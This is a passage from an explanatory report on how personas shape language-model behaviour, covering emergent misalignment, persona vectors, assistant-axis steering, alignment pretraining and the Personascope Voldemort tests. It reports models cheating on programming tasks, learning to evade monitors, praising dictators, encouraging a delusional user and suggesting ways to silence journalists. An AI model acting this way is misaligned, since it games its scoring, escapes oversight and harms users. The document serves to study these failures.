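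Errors that make a model look worse are harder to explain as hypocrisy. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), models' questionnaire answers differed from their behaviour in concrete scenarios by 22.7 percentage points on average. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was in acting rashly when upset, which the answers often overstated. The answers may have repeated how people describe themselves. Song and colleagues' models were also often wrong about habits that there was little reason to hide.

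Lack of self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation for o3, which recognised that its plan went against what the user wanted. But METR's question tested only whether o3 knew the action was wrong, not whether it could predict that it would do it. METR's own explanation is that its tasks resemble the ones on which developers train models to get high scores, where cheating can earn a high score, while developers teach models to follow users' wishes in other kinds of training. A model could learn to cheat from the first kind of training and to condemn cheating from the second, with nothing forcing the two to agree.

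The same explanation fits the results on preferences. Preferences predicted donation advice closely, reading accuracy hardly at all, and tool use not at all. Developers could test the explanation by training a model not to cheat, first only in conversation and then in programming tasks too, and measuring how much it cheats on unseen tasks of both kinds. METR suggests that more varied training of this sort might be enough, but says this is uncertain.

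If the problem is a lack of self-knowledge, developers can train a model on records of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, which got better at predicting the behaviour in those records. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the training. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other evaluations.

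Punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could make hypocrisy worse. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses, and cites experiments in which models learned to evade a monitor. METR suggests instead fixing the flaw in the scoring program that lets the cheating earn a high score.

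## When a persona changes behaviour as well as voice

A model can condemn cheating in conversation and still cheat on programming tasks, perhaps because developers train it separately for conversation and programming. Yet training on one narrow task sometimes changes how a model behaves on seemingly unrelated tasks. Such cases are the best evidence that a persona can affect a model's behaviour as well as its voice.

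### From insecure code to praise for dictators

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. They call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against what people want from it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

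The model can't have copied its praise for dictators from training examples that contained only code. Marks and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names then stated that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the 1880s. Results like this are called weird generalization.

Marks and colleagues explain both cases with the persona selection model, their view that later training selects and refines one of the many characters, real and fictional, that a language model learns to predict in pre-training. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is, and Bayes' rule gives a rough version of the update:

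$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{reply}) \;\propto\; P(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{character})\; P(\text{character})$$

Here is an invented example with three possible characters and one training example, a program with a hidden security flaw that nobody asked for.

| Character | Share before | Chance of writing the flaw | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 98% | 0.1% | 20% |
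| Careless | 1.5% | 10% | 30% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 50% | 50% |

A real model changes much more gradually, but in the same direction. Once the malicious character has a large share, it also affects answers about marriage or money. If the user had asked for a flawed program to use in a security course, all three characters would have written it, so the example wouldn't have favoured any of them. Developers can use this as a safeguard, called inoculation prompting, by adding a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts.

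### What the character leaves unexplained

Marks and colleagues also cite a model trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and red tie. It's hard to see why training would have rewarded that claim, but a human shopkeeper might well make it.

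More direct evidence comes from inside the models. Researchers found an internal feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also activates when the model reads quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing a related part of the internal state during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and that adding it to an untouched model produced misalignment.

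Still, Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. The language model may have goals of its own and only play the assistant, or it may have no goals and work like a simulator that runs the character. In one of their tests, a user flips a coin to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 will solve a dice problem or plan the poisoning of a city's water supply. When the researchers had the model continue the user's message, it wrote that the coin had come up heads, which meant the dice problem, 88% of the time and tails 1%. The base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. Post-training had therefore affected what the model wrote for the user as well as for the assistant, and Marks and colleagues conclude that the strict Bayesian reading is probably too strong. They add that current tools may detect features left over from pre-training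 more easily than new ones, and that much longer reinforcement learning could produce goals that belong to no character.

A character can't use knowledge the model lacks, so training could select a conscientious paediatrician who cares about the child but still recommends aspirin.

Other researchers explain emergent misalignment differently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares models' ratings of five kinds of moral concern before and after training on insecure code. After the training, most of the models rated all five near the top of the scale, including those they had previously rated lower. The paper interprets this as the assistant losing its moral distinctions, which is not the same as taking on a villain's values. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varies between questions, and that a model's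 internal state before the training partly predicts which questions it will answer badly. This fits the idea that the training draws on something already in the model, but it doesn't show that this is a character. A single misalignment rate can't show which explanation is right because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out, two models with the same rate can misbehave in entirely different ways.

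### Directions for traits and for the assistant

If characters shape behaviour, changing a model's internal representation of its character should change what it does. Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal state that correspond to traits such as evil, flattery or a tendency to make things up. Researchers can find such a direction by subtracting one average internal state from another, as Yu and colleagues did for moral concerns. According to Marks and colleagues, adding a persona vector to the internal state produces the matching behaviour. Prompts and training data also shift a model along these vectors, so prompted and trained personas probably share some internal mechanisms.

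Persona vectors can also help developers check training data before they use it. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers took twenty sets of text, covering four subjects at five levels of wrongness, and ran them through Qwen2.5-7B. Within each subject, the more wrong the text was, the higher it tended to score on the directions for dishonesty and overconfidence. The method could rank texts within a subject, but no single cut-off worked for all four.

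Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents the assistant itself. They chose 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost, and wrote five prompts for each. With 240 questions per prompt, they got 1,200 responses for every role. They discarded the responses in which the model didn't play the role, averaged the internal state over the rest, and computed

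$$v = \text{average state}_{\text{default assistant}} - \text{average state}_{\text{other roles}}$$

The researchers did this in versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, already had something like this direction. When they steered base models towards the assistant end by adding a multiple of $v$ to the internal state, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people.

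Steering slightly away from the assistant made the models take on roles more fully. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named its developer, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering further produced a theatrical style, and Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose. The direction also affects style, so a change of voice under steering isn't enough to show a change in values.

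A prompted persona can change much more than a model's wording. When 1,100 prompts told models to play someone who would help with a harmful request, they gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Steering the models towards the assistant persona made harmful answers significantly less common, usually without a refusal. When playing a violent environmentalist, Llama suggested vandalism and cyber attacks against a business, but with steering it suggested a boycott.

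A persona's distance from the assistant only roughly predicts how the model behaves. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave harmful answers more often after playing the demon. Across roles, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52.

Models can also drift away from the assistant without being told to play a role, especially when users discuss their emotional problems or press a model about its own consciousness. In one simulated conversation, Qwen told a user who was becoming delusional that he was a pioneer of a new kind of mind. Lu and colleagues reduced such behaviour by setting a floor $\tau$ for how far the internal state $h$ extends along the axis:

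$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $v$ has length 1, the floor is 5 and the state extends only 2 units along the axis, the formula adds 3 units. A state already above the floor doesn't change. Applying the floor cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The figure may be too high because the researchers used the same tests to choose the floor and the layers to apply it to. They also simulated the users and didn't test any frontier models.

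### Stories about AI in the training text

If the assistant draws on characters from the training text, the AI characters there should matter most. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary text, and another got text with most discussion of AI removed. Two others got ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

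The researchers then asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between two actions. One question was whether to build a successor that shares the developers' goals or one that secretly serves the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions that the artificial documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
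| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The improvement on the other questions suggests that the model did more than memorise answers, and much of that improvement remained after later training. When both models had received the same fine-tuning and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

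But choosing the better of two written options is easier than acting well. The extra documents described what a good AI would do, so the model may mainly have learned which option to pick. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small for longer tasks with tools, where conduct is easier to observe. They also trained each model only once, and training on the good documents lowered scores on general capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

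*Social Priors* (2026) shows that models can state the same belief about people but behave differently. Researchers trained models on two collections of documents that portrayed AI users as antisocial, then measured how often the models endorsed a bleak view of people and how much money they sent in a trust game. When 1% of the training text came from either collection, the models endorsed the bleak view 64.4% of the time, up from 13.3% after training on web text alone. But they sent an average of $4.38 after training on one collection and $5.41 after the other.

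### Whether good traits spread as easily

A company that wants to train a virtuous assistant needs good traits to spread beyond the training examples, as bad ones can. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on bad advice in many fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on good advice in the same fields did not. That shows good advice is safe, but not whether it spreads good traits, because GPT-4o already behaved well in most conversations and had little room to improve.

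The three invented characters suggest another reason. Suppose the honest, careless and malicious programmers write sound code 99.9%, 90% and 50% of the time. One sound program then raises the honest character's share only from 98% to 98.4%, while one flawed program cuts it to 20%. Nearly everyone behaves well when it requires no sacrifice, so ordinary good behaviour is weak evidence of good character.

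By the same reasoning, good examples should help a lot once a model has gone wrong. Each secure program roughly halves the odds of the malicious character relative to the honest one, so ten reduce them about a thousandfold. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

It also predicts that a model learns more from a good act when a worse character would have acted differently. The artificial documents that Tice and colleagues used often show an AI considering and then rejecting a harmful action that would benefit it. This might partly explain why the documents worked so well, though nobody has compared them with documents about easy good deeds. In that experiment, good examples had a larger effect than bad ones, perhaps because ordinary text already contains many stories about dangerous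 AI. But the good documents didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained them on harmful examples.

Strengthening one good trait can partly repair others. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then steered the model towards honesty with two methods. Both raised the honesty score well above its original level, to 79.4% and 74.6%, but lowered the misaligned rate only to 24.2% and 20.8%, respectively.

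But good character doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to be loving, to promote human flourishing, or to be malicious. They then tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% | 42.9% | 45.4% | 34.1% |
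| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7% | 47.9% | 47.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 44.5% | 46.6% | 35.8% |

The malicious persona lowered every score by 8 to 19 points, while the good personas' effects ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 3. Part of the difference comes from the training material, because the malicious persona's description included an instruction to give subtly misleading advice.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on one subject carried flattery and confident fabrication into other subjects much more strongly than they carried evil. This is more reassuring about villain personas than expert ones, because a user who can't check an answer would miss confident fabrication.

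### Four versions of Voldemort

These findings show that a persona can change conduct, but not that it usually does. Berczi, Kim and colleagues measured voice and conduct separately with Personascope, a set of 30 test items released in June 2026. Some items check whether a model claims to be the character and keeps claiming it under pressure. Five components make up an adoption score from 0 to 1. Another six make up a value-drift score, which mainly reflects how much more willing the model becomes to help with harmful requests or express harmful views.

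Researchers gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in four ways. Two used the prompt, which contained either 32 biographical examples or a two-sentence instruction to be Voldemort and answer in character. The other two used fine-tuning, and in one of those the persona was meant to appear only when the prompt contained a special tag. They also tried the sentence "You are Lord Voldemort" on its own.

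| Method | Adoption | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning with a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence instruction | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Bare name | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The model introduced itself as Voldemort in nearly the same way with each of the four main methods. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in the prompt refused. The tagged version recommended restrictive media laws and criminal charges, although its average drift was only 0.09. The ordinary fine-tuned version suggested finding compromising information about the journalists, and the version with the two-sentence instruction suggested turning the public against them.

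The bare name produced most of the identity but less than a third of the drift. Four versions of an added instruction to answer or stay in character raised the drift score to between 0.56 and 0.66. A prompt like "You are a mathematician" resembles the bare name, so it may produce a mathematician's voice without the habits of checking, though Berczi and colleagues didn't test expert personas.

Spiral, a persona with a distinctive voice that GPT-4o can fall into, scored 0.81 for adoption yet refused all 40 harmful requests. It also scored 96 and 94 out of 100 on two tests of its values. Another persona, Thor, first appeared in a model with emergent misalignment. The model tested with this persona called itself Thor in all eight trials but also refused all 40 harmful requests, even though its prompt told it to disregard ethical limits. For these two personas, the view that conditioning copies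 only the surface is largely right.

How fully a model adopts a persona depends on the model as well as the persona. The Voldemort instruction scored 0.96 for adoption in Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.35 in Claude Haiku 4.5, which mostly kept speaking as an assistant. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character training is the likely reason.

Most of these results rest on eight samples per question, or 32 for the main Voldemort comparisons. Question wording also had a large effect. One measure of how often Voldemort defended his claims in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when open questions replaced leading ones. A second judge model gave similar scores for the main comparisons, which suggests that the results don't depend heavily on the choice of judge, though they may still depend on how the questions were worded.

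A more basic limit is that value drift counts only changes for the worse. Berczi and colleagues included a scientist, Curie, as a harmless comparison, and the model adopted her identity deeply with almost no drift. If playing Curie had made the model more honest or more careful with evidence, the score would have been the same. Personascope can therefore detect when a model adopts a villain's values along with his voice, but not when it adopts a good person's.

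The researchers also found no case of high drift with low adoption, and take this to mean that behaviour changes only when the model adopts the identity. But they may have found no such case because nearly every trial began by giving the model a named character. A model trained on insecure code can start recommending crimes without claiming to be anyone in particular.

### Prompting, training and steering compared

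A prompt changes only the model's input, so a later instruction can undo it. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, which changes its default behaviour. Steering changes the model's internal state as it writes, regardless of the prompt.

Maiya and colleagues compared all three methods with eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. For their own method, they wrote about ten statements describing each character and had a larger model answer questions in that character. They trained each small model to prefer those answers to its own ordinary ones. They then had the small model write reflections on its character and hold conversations with itself, and trained it further on both.

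To test how robust each persona was, the researchers told the models to stop role-playing and answer naturally. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the response. Models with prompted personas often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steered personas held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and steering sometimes produced exaggerated or incoherent text. Trained personas were the most robust on average.

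This seems to conflict with Personascope, where a two-sentence prompt produced a deeper persona than fine-tuning did. A commenter on the post by Berczi and colleagues raised the same objection and asked whether larger models are better at following prompts. Model size may explain part of the difference, since Maiya and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The training also differed. Maiya and colleagues trained their models on reflections and conversations, which gave them much more material about the character.

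However, the classifier recognised a persona by how it wrote, so the test measures voice more than conduct. Maiya and colleagues say that their training changes manner more than content. When a user asked where to buy steroids, all three versions of Llama refused. The ordinary one did so in a few words, the caring one gently suggested healthier approaches, and the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger.

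Developers who fine-tune a model have some control over how far a trait spreads. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found a regular relationship between how strongly a trait appears on the subject used for training and how strongly it appears elsewhere. It was much the same in Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Lower learning rates or shorter training reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the trait. Training only the later layers was a better way to limit the spread of unsafe behaviour, because the model still learned it on the training subject but showed less of it elsewhere. A developer who wants good conduct to spread might need to include the earlier layers, though that is a guess from results on bad behaviour.

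Training can change a model's style without much changing which model it claims to be. In experiments from August 2026, researchers had GPT, Claude and Gemini models act as teachers, answering questions while imitating one another, then fine-tuned other models, the students, on the answers. Across 36 runs, the students' writing moved towards the imitated model by about 11 percentage points, as measured by a classifier. Their claims to be that model rose by only 0.3 points compared with students of the same teacher writing normally. They were still about 18 points more likely than students trained on human answers to claim to be the model that had actually written the answers. DeepSeek was a partial exception and sometimes took on the imitated identity too. The researchers measured only how the students wrote and who they claimed to be, so the experiments don't show whether the students behaved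 like the model they sounded like or the one that had taught them.
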